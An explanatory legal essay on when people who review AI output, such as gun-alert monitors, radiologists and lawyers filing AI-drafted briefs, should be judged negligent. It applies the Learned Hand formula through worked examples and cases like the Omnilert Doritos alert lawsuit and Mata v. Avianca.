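# When a human reviewer of AI output should be judged negligent

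## What does a reviewer of AI output do, and what does negligence mean?

Many organisations that use AI systems assign a person, the reviewer, to approve, correct or reject the output, or take over from the system, before it harms anyone. Negligence is the part of civil law under which people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The outcome of a lawsuit that four students brought in Maryland in November 2026 depends on both the reviewer's role and the meaning of negligence.

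The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, gives this account on its web page *Omnilert Litigation*. On 20 October 2025, the students were outside Kenwood High School, eating chips and waiting for a ride home from football practice. Software from the company Omnilert, which scans school camera footage for firearms, mistook the bag of chips for a gun. The people who check alerts for Omnilert missed the mistake and passed the alert on to the school district and the police. Officials there saw within two minutes that there was no gun and cancelled the alert. More than ten minutes later, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's resource officer without checking whether it was still active. The officer forwarded it, and county police arrived with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched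 them. These are allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

Whoever passed the alert on was not necessarily careless, even though the supposed gun was a bag of Doritos. A missed error proves only that the review failed that once. Careful people miss things too, and an employer can arrange a job so badly that nobody could do it well. When has a reviewer who lets an AI system's error through been negligent, and when is the miss bad luck or somebody else's fault?

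According to the complaint, as summarized in the Bot Mutiny blog post *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the software gave a 90% confidence score that the bag was a gun. The complaint also points to Maryland's inspector general for education, who found that over 99% of the alerts the software raised in the county's schools were false positives and needed no police response. The score alone gave a reviewer a reason to forward the image, but a reviewer who knew how often the alerts were false had a reason to examine it closely first.

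### Four kinds of review

A reviewer of AI output is usually called a "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define this as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. A human "on the loop" oversees the process as it runs. This distinction is too coarse for judging whether a reviewer was careful enough, because what a careful person would do depends on how much time they have, what they can see and what they have the power to change. Reviewers do at least four different jobs.

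Omnilert's staff approve each output before it takes effect. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that alerts above a set threshold go to the company's monitoring staff, who pass them to school security, and school officials then decide whether to call the police. Omnilert's staff must decide quickly, because a real gunman would not wait. They have little information, all of it selected by the software, typically some video and an enlarged image of the suspected weapon. Their authority is narrow but important, since they can stop an alert but cannot send police. A lawyer who signs a brief drafted by an AI system also approves an output before it takes effect, but has hours or days to review it and can consult a law library.

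Developers (the organisations that build AI systems) and deployers (those that put the systems to use and set the reviewer's task) may rely heavily on human review. Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, which uses gun-detection software from ZeroEyes, describes a system that sends an alert for anything remotely like a gun and relies on people to sort out the false alarms. With a threshold that low, the reviewer effectively makes the decision. The review can still fail, as it apparently did at ZeroEyes when a Florida school went into lockdown over a clarinet, according to TechSpot.

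Reading the evidence alongside the AI is a different job. A radiologist has the whole scan as well as the software's marks on it, could write the report without the software, and has authority over what the report says. The clock is the day's workload. Police work has its own version. In ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), the complaint of a Tennessee woman, Angela Lipps, describes a detective in Fargo, North Dakota, who sought a warrant for her arrest after another department's face-recognition software had produced her photo as a lead. She alleges that she differed from the woman in the surveillance footage in build, facial features and tattoos. Nobody had to decide in seconds. By the police timeline in Coen's *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (2026), prosecutors had the file for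 a month before they issued charges, and a judge then reviewed it too. Lipps spent about six months in jail. (Her reported claims are for civil-rights violations, false arrest and malicious prosecution, so negligence is not the only route to court after a bad review.)

Some reviewers act only after the system has made its decision, either by deciding appeals or by checking a sample. A content moderator who hears a user's appeal against an automatic removal often has more time than the system took, and better information, because the user has given a reason to think the removal was wrong. Reversing the removal can prevent only future harm. A reviewer who checks a sample has less information, because no complaint identifies the error, and no human reviews the outputs outside the sample.

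The last job is to monitor a running system and be ready to take over. A driver whose car is steering itself can see the road and brake at any moment, so in principle the driver has full authority. But the driver may have nothing to do for an hour and then have only a second or two to do everything required.

Not everyone in these jobs is there mainly to catch mistakes. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might fill, only one of which involves correcting errors. Another is accountability, which means having someone to answer for the decision. A person placed there only for accountability may become a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Even a reviewer with real control may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to take the absence of an alert as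 a sign that nothing is wrong, despite contrary evidence.

### What a negligence claim requires

In American law, a plaintiff suing for negligence must generally prove four things (Jaeger, 2025, *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*): the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty to act with care (duty), the defendant fell short of that care (breach), the plaintiff was injured (damage), and the breach caused the injury (causation). The judge usually decides whether a duty existed, and the jury decides whether the defendant breached it.

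When a reviewer's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, duty is usually easy to establish, because anyone who creates such a risk must generally take reasonable care. Courts are more reluctant to find a duty when the loss is only financial or emotional. Causation can be harder to establish. Omnilert might argue that its reviewers' mistake had no further effect once officials had cancelled the alert, and that the principal's screenshot started a new chain of events. The students can answer that without the forwarded alert, the principal would have had nothing to screenshot.

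Most of the argument about reviewers concerns breach. To show breach, the plaintiff has to identify a specific precaution that the defendant failed to take, as Pandya (2025) explains to law students in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*. For example, the plaintiff could claim that the reviewer should have watched the seconds of video before the flagged frame, but saying only that the reviewer should have been more careful is not enough.

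Courts judge negligence by comparing the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, an imaginary figure of ordinary prudence in the same circumstances. An English court settled in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) that following one's own best judgment is not enough. Menlove had stacked hay so that it was liable to catch fire, ignored warnings for five weeks, and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyer argued that he was not very intelligent, but the court still held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. A reviewer can therefore be negligent despite being sincere and hard-working. The reasonable person does not foresee every foolish act, but the English scholar Percy Winfield said that such a person guards against other people's negligence when experience shows it to be common. One would want something close to this from a person who checks a system with a known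 record of false alarms.

A court judges skilled work by what a reasonably competent member of the profession, such as a radiologist or lawyer, would have done, and it holds an amateur who takes on a professional's task to the same standard. In medical cases the plaintiff normally needs an expert witness to say what the standard was and how the defendant departed from it, unless the departure is so gross that a layperson can see it. A practice that a respectable minority of the profession follows can meet the standard. Custom is strong evidence but not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for going to sea without working radios even though the trade had no general custom of carrying them. This matters for AI review because its customs are new. An expert can say more about how competent radiologists read a scan on their own than about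 how they read one that comes with an AI system's opinion.

Negligence also has grades, and their definitions vary by jurisdiction. Ordinary negligence is any failure of reasonable care. Gross negligence is a far larger departure, close to indifference to an obvious danger, and it can allow punitive damages or defeat a legal immunity that covers ordinary mistakes. Criminal negligence is an offence, and under the Model Penal Code, a template for many American states, it requires a gross deviation from reasonable care regarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the defendant should have noticed. The prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil plaintiff need only show that negligence is more likely than not. The Maryland students allege both ordinary and gross negligence.

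Comparative fault divides responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if the employer itself took every care. Because of this rule, many reviewers are not sued personally. The students have sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials, but not the Omnilert employees who looked at the picture.

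### Carroll Towing and the Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal in the Second Circuit about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges moored outside it. A tug came in a strong wind to fetch a barge from the next pier, but a line between the two groups of barges was in the way. The tug's captain sent a deckhand and a "harbormaster", who worked for the company chartering the tug, to make sure the *Anna C*'s group was safely moored and then throw off the line. They adjusted the ropes to their satisfaction, threw off the line and returned to the tug. It had gone about seventy-five feet when all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge, and it sank. Two nearby tugs had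 pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the attendant who should have been aboard, had left twenty-one hours before the accident and later invented a story to explain his absence.

Was it a failure of care to leave the barge empty? Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. One judge had called an absence gross negligence; others had excused it. Hand's explanation was that the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

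B < P × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bargee costs $10 for the day and that his absence adds one chance in a hundred of a $5,000 loss. The expected loss is $50, and saving the $10 is negligent. (P here is the added chance of harm from going without the precaution, not the whole chance of an accident.)

Hand himself used no numbers. He reasoned that in a crowded wartime harbour, with barges constantly moving during the short January days, it was foreseeable that somebody would do hasty work. He weighed that against the bargee's freedom, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that it was fair to require a bargee to be aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had some excuse. The barge's owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking, and the tug's owner and the harbourmaster's employer bore a third each. Those two companies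 split the damage from the collision between them, because the men handling the ropes would have ignored a bargee's protests even if he had been aboard.

This case involves two kinds of reviewer: the deckhand and the harbormaster, who approved the moorings before anyone relied on them, and the bargee, whose job was to monitor. Hand used the formula only for the bargee's absence, to define the duty of the company that owned the barge. He didn't use the formula when he treated the deckhand and the harbormaster as negligent for wrongly approving the ropes. The formula therefore began as a test of whether an organisation should have had somebody watching, and applying it to how carefully an individual checked requires further argument.

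### How far courts and juries use it

Courts sometimes do reason in Hand's terms. Jaeger's example is *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corp.* (1988), which concerned review by sampling. The bank checked signatures on only a small, random share of the cheques it paid, and forged ones got through. Its customer argued that the bank should have examined every cheque. Doing so would have cost about $125,000 more a year and caught few if any more forgeries, so the bank won. In 2010 the American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law many judges follow, listed the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors in judging whether someone took reasonable care.

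Critics reply that mostly law professors use this formula. Wright (2003) argued that even Richard Posner, the judge who did most to promote it, and his like-minded colleague Frank Easterbrook had never managed to settle the question of negligence with it. Zipursky (2007), in *Sleight of Hand*, found no evidence that jurors understand ordinary care in its terms. Judges usually tell jurors to decide whether the defendant used reasonable care, with little elaboration, and the parties seldom give them figures for B, P and L.

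Another objection is that Hand's test compares the total burden of precautions with total expected losses, regardless of who bears them. Atiq (2026), in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, would instead compare individuals, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the person who stands to lose most. The difference could be large in AI review, because a few extra seconds on each of a million outputs add up to a lot of time, while the harm from skipping them may fall on one person, such as a teenager who is handcuffed.

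Jaeger tested what jurors do with the three inputs when they have them. In five experiments, 1,046 people read simple negligence cases that stated B, P and L in plain language, then judged whether the defendant had acted unreasonably. They were harsher when the precaution cost less than the expected harm, as the formula predicts. But they were also harsher when the risk was higher, and especially when harm was more probable, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. This held even when Jaeger told them whether a cost-benefit analysis favored the precaution. Reading a short vignette is very different from sitting through a trial. Still, if the Maryland case reaches a jury, the inspector general's 99% may hurt the defendants more than any estimate of what a second look would have cost.

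## How does the Learned Hand formula apply to approving an AI output?

In *Carroll Towing*, the choice was between keeping a bargee aboard and leaving the barge empty. A reviewer of AI output is usually already at the desk, so a lawsuit is more likely to be about how much longer they should have looked. The formula works for steps this small. One more minute of review is due if

cost of the minute < error rate × loss × rise in catch rate

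The error rate is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, and the loss is the harm one wrong output causes if the reviewer approves it. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects, and the last term is how much the extra minute raises that rate.

People tend to leave out the last term, the share of mistakes the review would catch. Suppose a system is wrong once in a hundred outputs and each mistake costs $20,000. The expected harm is $200 per output. A review is due only if it costs less than the part of that $200 it would prevent, so a minute of review that would catch no mistakes isn't due, however dangerous the output.

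Hand's P is limited in the same way. In *Mesman v. Crane Pro Services* (2005), a federal appeals court described it as the probability of the accident that the precaution would have prevented.

Failing to take a precaution is irrelevant if the precaution was unlikely to have prevented the harm, even if it was easy to take and the danger was real. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc.* (1987), Dula McCarty sued a resort outside Chicago after an intruder forced open a sliding glass door and attacked her in her room. She argued that the resort should have had a better lock, more guards and tighter control of room keys, among other things. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit called the point about keys irrelevant, because the intruder was extremely unlikely to have come through the front door. Similarly, a lawyer's failure to proofread an AI-drafted brief for spelling is irrelevant if the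 harmful error was an invented case.

In *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corporation* (Breyer, 1988), a bank that had stopped checking every signature won largely because the extra checks would have caught so few additional forgeries. Staff examined every signature on cheques above $1,000. Between $100 and $1,000, they examined only suspicious cheques and a random 1% of the rest. When the bank had examined every cheque by hand, forgeries still cost it $10,000 to $15,000 a year, and a bank official's study put the loss under the new routine in the same range. The $125,000 a year spent on full checking had therefore prevented almost no additional loss. Breyer added that even if the new routine had missed a few more forgeries, the customer would have needed evidence that the extra loss was unreasonable compared with the saving. He also distinguished cases in which courts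 had found banks careless for examining no cheques at all.

The comparison favours organisations that deploy AI a little too much. A bank must ordinarily reimburse an innocent customer for a forged cheque, so it has a financial reason to get the balance right. A company whose errors harm strangers has much less reason to do so until somebody sues.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are assumed. Each error that gets through costs $20,000, and review time costs $1 a minute. After t minutes on an output, the reviewer's catch rate is

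0.7 × (1 − e^(−t/2))

The 0.7 means that this reviewer can find at most 70% of the errors, however long they look. The rest of the expression makes the early minutes the most productive, as in most searches. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) explains that the first checks find the obvious errors, while deeper ones require redoing the work independently, consulting outside sources or calling in an expert.

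With an error rate of 1%, the minutes are worth this much:

| Minute of review | Catch rate at its end | Harm that this minute prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 28% | $55 |
| 2nd | 44% | $33 |
| 4th | 61% | $12 |
| 6th | 67% | $4.50 |
| 8th | 69% | $1.70 |
| 10th | 70% | $0.60 |

The tenth minute costs $1 and prevents 60 cents of harm, so it is not due. To find the exact stopping point, note that the catch rate rises by 0.35 × e^(−t/2) per minute. Review should stop when

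error rate × $20,000 × 0.35 × e^(−t/2) = $1

At a 1% error rate, the left side starts at $70 a minute, and the review time due is t = 2 × ln 70, or about 8.5 minutes. At 0.1%, it starts at $7, and the review time due is 2 × ln 7, or about 3.9 minutes. At 0.01%, it starts at 70 cents, which is less than the minute costs, so no review is due. The same holds for any error rate below one in 7,000 outputs.

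A system that errs a tenth as often should therefore still get almost half as much review. On these numbers, reasonable care means spending the full 8.5 minutes, and a reviewer who does so misses 31% of the errors, so a missed error is weak evidence that the reviewer was careless.

Once an error is known, it is hard to remember that it was one output in a hundred. Simons, in *Negligence* (1999), compares a fair judgment to stopping a videotape at the moment of the decision and asking what the person should have done. He warns that people who know an accident happened rate the decision as much riskier. A juror who treated the output as certain to be wrong would put the due time at 17.7 minutes, more than double the right answer.

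Now suppose that the error rate is 1% and the deployer allows only one minute per output, so the reviewer catches 28% of the errors instead of 69%. The quota saves about $7.50 of review time per output but allows about $83 of harm that a longer review would have prevented. The skipped precaution was worth eleven times its cost, which leaves the question of whether the reviewer or the deployer is in breach.

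The negligence is not the reviewer's if they used the minute well. Looking longer would have meant breaking a rule and perhaps losing their job, while the deployer could have bought the extra time for $7.50. But the reviewer is still responsible for how they use the minute they have, and the quota does not excuse clicking "approve" after ten seconds. Doing so saves 83 cents of time but catches under 6% of the errors, forgoing about $44 of prevented harm.

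Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, points out that Hand was deciding whether the barge's owner had been negligent, yet weighed the bargee's burden. The same confusion about whose burden counts could excuse a deployer, because defying a quota is a heavy burden for a reviewer, while lifting it may be a light one for the organisation that set it.

All of this assumes that somebody knows the error rate, but a reviewer often doesn't, since they see only the errors they catch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models how long a worker should check an AI system's drafts, notes that the rate has to come from audited drafts. A deployer can arrange an audit far more easily than a reviewer can.

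Underestimating the error rate also costs much more than overestimating it. In that model, a worker who underestimates the rate by a factor of m incurs a loss proportional to m − 1 − ln m. For a worker who overestimates it by the same factor, the corresponding figure is ln m − 1 + 1/m, which is smaller. In the worked example, a reviewer who mistakes a 1% error rate for 0.1% stops after 3.9 minutes, at a net loss of about $13.40 per output. One who mistakes 0.1% for 1% wastes about $2.80. The over-trusting reviewer also finishes sooner, and may look like the better worker to a manager who measures only speed. A reviewer who doesn't know the error rate therefore has good reason to check for longer, and a deployer that has never measured it may have skipped one of the cheapest precautions.

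### The cost of overriding a correct output

Reviewers can cause harm as well as prevent it. A radiologist may dismiss a tumour that the software correctly marked, or a moderator may restore a threat that the system had rightly removed.

Courts can count this cost, though they seldom do. Joseph Halek, an elevator mechanic at a naval base, was trying to retrieve a bolt from beside a pulley. The Navy had put a metal cage around the pulley to protect workers, but the cage was bolted to the floor and blocked the safe way to reach in. Halek reached around it, tripped and caught his hand in the machinery. In *Halek v. United States of America*, Posner (1999) upheld a finding that the Navy had been negligent. He remarked that a precaution against one type of accident can make another type more likely, and that this effect should count as a cost of the precaution.

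Perry finds that courts and scholars have mostly ignored such costs when they fall on anyone but the defendant. His example is a bus driver taking medical staff to a hospital. Slowing down would spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm, but it would cost the driver $50 and deprive patients of care worth $480. The usual reading of the Hand formula counts only the driver's $50, so not slowing down is negligent. Counting the patients' loss raises the cost to $530, which is more than the benefit. Perry argues that courts should count these side effects whenever they are reasonably foreseeable. In AI review they nearly always are, because anyone who can override a system can do so wrongly.

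With this cost included, another minute of review is due if

cost of the minute + cost of any added wrong overrides < error rate × loss × rise in catch rate

Correct outputs vastly outnumber wrong ones, so even a small rate of wrong overrides adds up. Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that a reviewer wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs, however long they look, and that each mistake costs $2,000, or about $20 per output reviewed. If the system errs 1% of the time, 8.5 minutes of review prevents $138 of harm and is still well worth having. If the system errs 0.1% of the time, 3.9 minutes of review prevents only $12 of harm, which is less than the wrong overrides cost, so it would be better not to have this reviewer check the outputs at all.

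The due time also no longer shrinks smoothly as the system improves. More than five minutes of review is due when the error rate is just above about 0.2%, and none is due just below it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* finds similar jumps in its own model, where a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can switch the best choice from checking the AI's work to accepting it unchecked. This could make trials difficult, because two honest experts who estimated the error rate at 0.15% and 0.25% would disagree about whether any review was due.

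Extra review time can also keep a reviewer from overriding a correct output. When it reduces both wrong approvals and wrong overrides, reasonable care requires more review than the simpler formula implies.

At Omnilert, overriding the system meant cancelling an alert, and doing so wrongly could leave a gunman unreported. That risk is a reason to forward a doubtful image, even for a reviewer who knows how often the system's alerts are false. It is a weaker reason for not watching a few more seconds of video, since watching could make both missed guns and false alarms less likely. The burden of watching longer is the delay if the gun turns out to be real.

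### How bias and fatigue change the answer

The catch rate in the worked example is for an alert reviewer who makes up their own mind. Automation bias can lower the maximum catch rate, because a reviewer who has accepted the system's reading may keep missing the error however long they look. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. Fatigue may leave the maximum unchanged but make reviewers take longer to reach it.

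The table shows how the worked example changes when bias halves the ceiling to 0.35 or when fatigue halves the speed of the climb. It leaves out the cost of wrong overrides.

| Reviewer | Due time, 1% error rate | Errors caught | Due time, 0.1% error rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and independent | 8.5 min | 69% | 3.9 min | 60% |
| Biased (ceiling halved) | 7.1 min | 34% | 2.5 min | 25% |
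| Tired (speed halved) | 14.2 min | 68% | 5.0 min | 50% |

The formula requires slightly less time from the biased reviewer than from the independent one, and the biased reviewer catches about half as many errors. More time would barely help. Raising the maximum share of errors this reviewer can catch to the independent reviewer's level would be worth up to about $69 per output at the 1% error rate, far more than the whole review costs. Having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's might do this.

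The tired reviewer has a duty to spend longer looking, but doing so is likely to make them more tired. At the 1% rate, a break that restored their speed would be worth up to about $8 per output.

When errors are rare, fatigue can remove the duty to check under the formula. If the system errs once in 5,000 outputs, an alert reviewer should spend about 40 seconds on each one. A tired reviewer need not check at all, because each minute of checking now prevents too little expected harm to justify the burden. The reviewer could then argue that they were too exhausted for checking to be worthwhile, and under the formula they would be right about that moment. The plaintiff's better claim is that somebody should have arranged a rest break earlier.

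### Systems that a reviewer cannot check

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (2026), the lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues that the Hand formula doesn't work for AI systems that are useful because they detect things people can't. His example is a hospital that uses AI to help doctors detect tumours of a kind never seen before. The system may rely on correlations between pixels that are too subtle for the human eye. A doctor asked to verify its output would face a burden B that, in Htin's words, "effectively approaches infinity". Either the calculation is meaningless, or the doctor is not negligent because no one could bear such a burden.

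Htin also thinks that courts that can't determine B will fall back on hindsight and reason that, since an accident happened, somebody must have failed to take a precaution. He uses this argument to support new duties for developers and deployers.

He is right that the doctor doesn't owe this check, but counting the difficulty as part of B makes the formula look more flawed than it is. The check takes the doctor the same minute as before, but it doesn't raise the catch rate, so it has no benefit and isn't required however small the burden. This is the ordinary result for a useless precaution, much as it was for tighter control of keys at McCarty's resort. The court can still ask whether other precautions were required.

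A reviewer who can't follow an AI system's reasoning often has several precautions available. A doctor may still be able to test the system's conclusion with a biopsy or a different kind of scan, and a lawyer can look up a citation without knowing how a language model produced it. Such tests are harder when the system reports that nothing is there, because a doctor can't biopsy a tumour that nobody has located. For those outputs, the useful precautions may come earlier. The hospital could try the system on old scans from patients whose later history it knows, or use it only alongside the examination it was already doing.

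If nothing of that kind works, the remaining precaution is not to use the system. Judges rarely find an activity negligent in itself, but the formula can still compare the system with the method it replaced. Suppose the system errs 1% of the time, each error costs $20,000 and no check can catch any of them. The expected harm is $200 per output. If the previous method erred half as often, going back to it would prevent $100 of harm per output, and the hospital should go back unless the system's other benefits are worth more than that. If the previous method erred twice as often, going back would add $200 of harm per output, so using the unchecked system would be the careful choice.

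Htin's example may be of the second kind. The hospital uses the system because it finds tumours that doctors miss, so switching it off would leave those tumours undetected. Requiring a doctor to sign off on each result in that situation would only provide someone to blame, without adding any safety.

### Whether serious harm calls for more care than the formula requires

The Hand formula requires another minute of review only if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden of reviewing. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, Keating (2003) argues that this is too little care when the harm is death or irreparable injury. Cost-benefit analysis puts every interest on one scale, so enough small conveniences can outweigh a life. He accepts that compensation can repair lesser injuries afterwards, but it can't repair a death, so people who impose such risks must treat others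 fairly when they impose them. He thinks it is unfair to weigh a devastating injury against a trivial benefit.

Keating takes two stricter standards from American safety statutes. One requires eliminating every significant risk of physical harm. The other, the feasibility standard, requires eliminating every significant risk that can be eliminated without crippling the activity. He also thinks juries agree with him, noting that product-liability lawyers warn each other almost never to argue that a safer design would have cost too much.

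Economists reply that further care is wasteful once each extra dollar spent on it prevents less than a dollar of harm. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell say that putting fairness ahead of welfare leaves people worse off overall. Guido Calabresi worried about spending millions to rescue a few identified people when the same money would save many more if spent on general safety. Keating answers that this reasoning could justify refusing nearly any rescue, because there is almost always a more efficient way to spend money on saving lives.

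The dispute matters less than one might expect when the question is how many minutes a reviewer should spend looking. Economists agree that severe harm calls for more care, because it makes L larger. If the loss in the worked example is $2 million instead of $20,000, the due time rises from 3.9 to 13.1 minutes at a 0.1% error rate, and from zero to 8.5 minutes at 0.01%. After 13.1 minutes the reviewer is within a tenth of a percentage point of the 70% ceiling, so a stricter standard could hardly improve the review.

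The two sides disagree about the other 30% of errors. With a $2 million loss and a 0.1% error rate, those errors account for about $600 of expected harm per output. If a second test would catch all of them for $700, the Hand formula would not require anyone to pay for it. The feasibility standard would require the deployer to pay if the risk was significant and the activity could survive the expense.

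Keating's argument is most persuasive when the $700 would otherwise be profit. It is weaker in a hospital with a fixed number of radiologists, where spending more time on one scan makes the next patient wait longer. That patient may also be at risk of death, and treating them fairly matters too.

The person-by-person comparison in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* falls between the two positions. The article contrasts two product cases. Ford argued that an $11 part for each car would have cost $137 million and prevented only $49.5 million of harm from exploding Pintos, and the jury still found it negligent. Simons cautions that this account is partly myth, since Ford did not rely on those figures when it decided not to strengthen the fuel tank. Maria Calles, who sued the lighter maker Scripto, argued that childproofing would have cost each buyer only cents, while a household with children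 stood to lose far more. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could find the company negligent. A patient could make the same argument against a hospital's quota if the extra review would have added only a few dollars to each patient's bill.

Weil also objects, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* (2023), that the formula leaves some harm with the victims even when everyone has been careful. In the original example, with a 1% error rate and a $20,000 loss, 8.5 minutes of review prevents $138 of the $200 in expected harm per output. The other $62 falls on the people harmed by errors the reviewer missed, and they have no claim for it in negligence.

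## How are people judged who sign AI output without checking it?

The Hand formula is easiest to apply when a reviewer skipped an easy check that would almost certainly have caught the error. The main example is lawyers who file AI-drafted briefs citing cases that don't exist. A language model can produce a case name, court, date and quotation that all look right, but anyone can check in about a minute whether the case exists.

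### From Mata v. Avianca to 2,334 cases

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in a Manhattan federal court. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

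Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, which is worse than carelessness. He punished them for failing to check the cases they cited and for defending those cases once they had reason to doubt them.

In 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started a database of decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The legal-data company Vaquill counted the database's American entries involving lawyers and found 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. Some of these decisions contain only a warning.

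New cases have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI tools. But the figures lag behind lawyers' behaviour, because a court may rule months after the filing. They also exclude invented citations that go unnoticed, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

### What judges have punished

In American federal courts, the main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. The rule allows lawyers to use AI, but they breach it if they sign without making that inquiry.

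Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes how a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson, cited four nonexistent cases in a 2025 brief for a client who was suing the city. When the federal court asked her for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four, and at a contempt hearing she offered three other cases instead. She admitted using AI only when the judge asked. The judge ordered her to pay $7,500, and in November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely for this and other misconduct, including neglecting clients.

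Other lawyers sincerely believe that the output has already been checked. LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) describes an example from a former Los Angeles homeowner's lawsuit against the insurer. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports seven fake citations across eight filings in the case. The lawyer who had used the AI platform said she believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself, but she was wrong. Under *Vaughan v. Menlove*, her sincerity would not be enough in a negligence case. A court would ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have confirmed what the tool did, and looking up one of the fake cases would have exposed the problem.

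A tool's reputation doesn't excuse people from checking its output. The lawyer in *United States v. Farris* (2026) had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product made for lawyers. The Sixth Circuit warned that even tools from trusted legal technology companies can produce errors.

The check a signer needs to make also depends on what the AI system invented. In a murder appeal in New Mexico, ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The lawyer needed to compare the brief with the trial record, because looking up citations would not have caught the invented testimony.

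### Why these rulings are not negligence verdicts

A judge can punish a lawyer for invented citations even if they harmed nobody, because the lawyer owes a duty to the court, but a negligence claim would fail without harm. Rule 11 limits the penalty to what will deter the lawyer and others from similar conduct, whereas negligence damages are meant to cover the loss. By Vaquill's count, the median penalty is $3,000 among American cases involving lawyers for which the database gives a dollar figure.

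Judges also consider what the lawyer did after somebody raised the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said that disclosing the AI use and apologising when they corrected the brief might have led to a lighter sanction. The largest figure, $110,204, comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which the court found a coverup because someone had deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that went with them. This later conduct would not affect whether the lawyer was negligent in signing the brief, so the size of a sanction is a poor measure of how careless the lawyer was in not checking it.

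A client's malpractice suit would test negligence directly. Washington State Bar News' *Fessing Up* (2025) quotes Washington's standard jury instruction, which requires the skill, care and diligence that a reasonable lawyer would use. It also quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who called filing a brief without checking its citations "always a bad idea". The client could therefore easily show breach, but might struggle to show damage. A client suing over lost litigation must usually prove that the case would have gone better without the lawyer's mistake, which may be hard if the lawyer used invented cases because no real ones helped.

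It is easier to prove that a lawyer's fake citations harmed the client when the court rules against the client because of them. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes one such case, in which a federal judge struck out a defendant's filings and entered a default judgment.

A lawyer generally owes no duty of care to an opponent, even one who has spent days looking for cases that don't exist. Courts can use sanctions to compensate the opponent instead. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. According to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026), a Michigan appeals court went further towards compensation by ordering a patient's lawyer to pay actual damages and expenses, with the trial court to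 set the amount.

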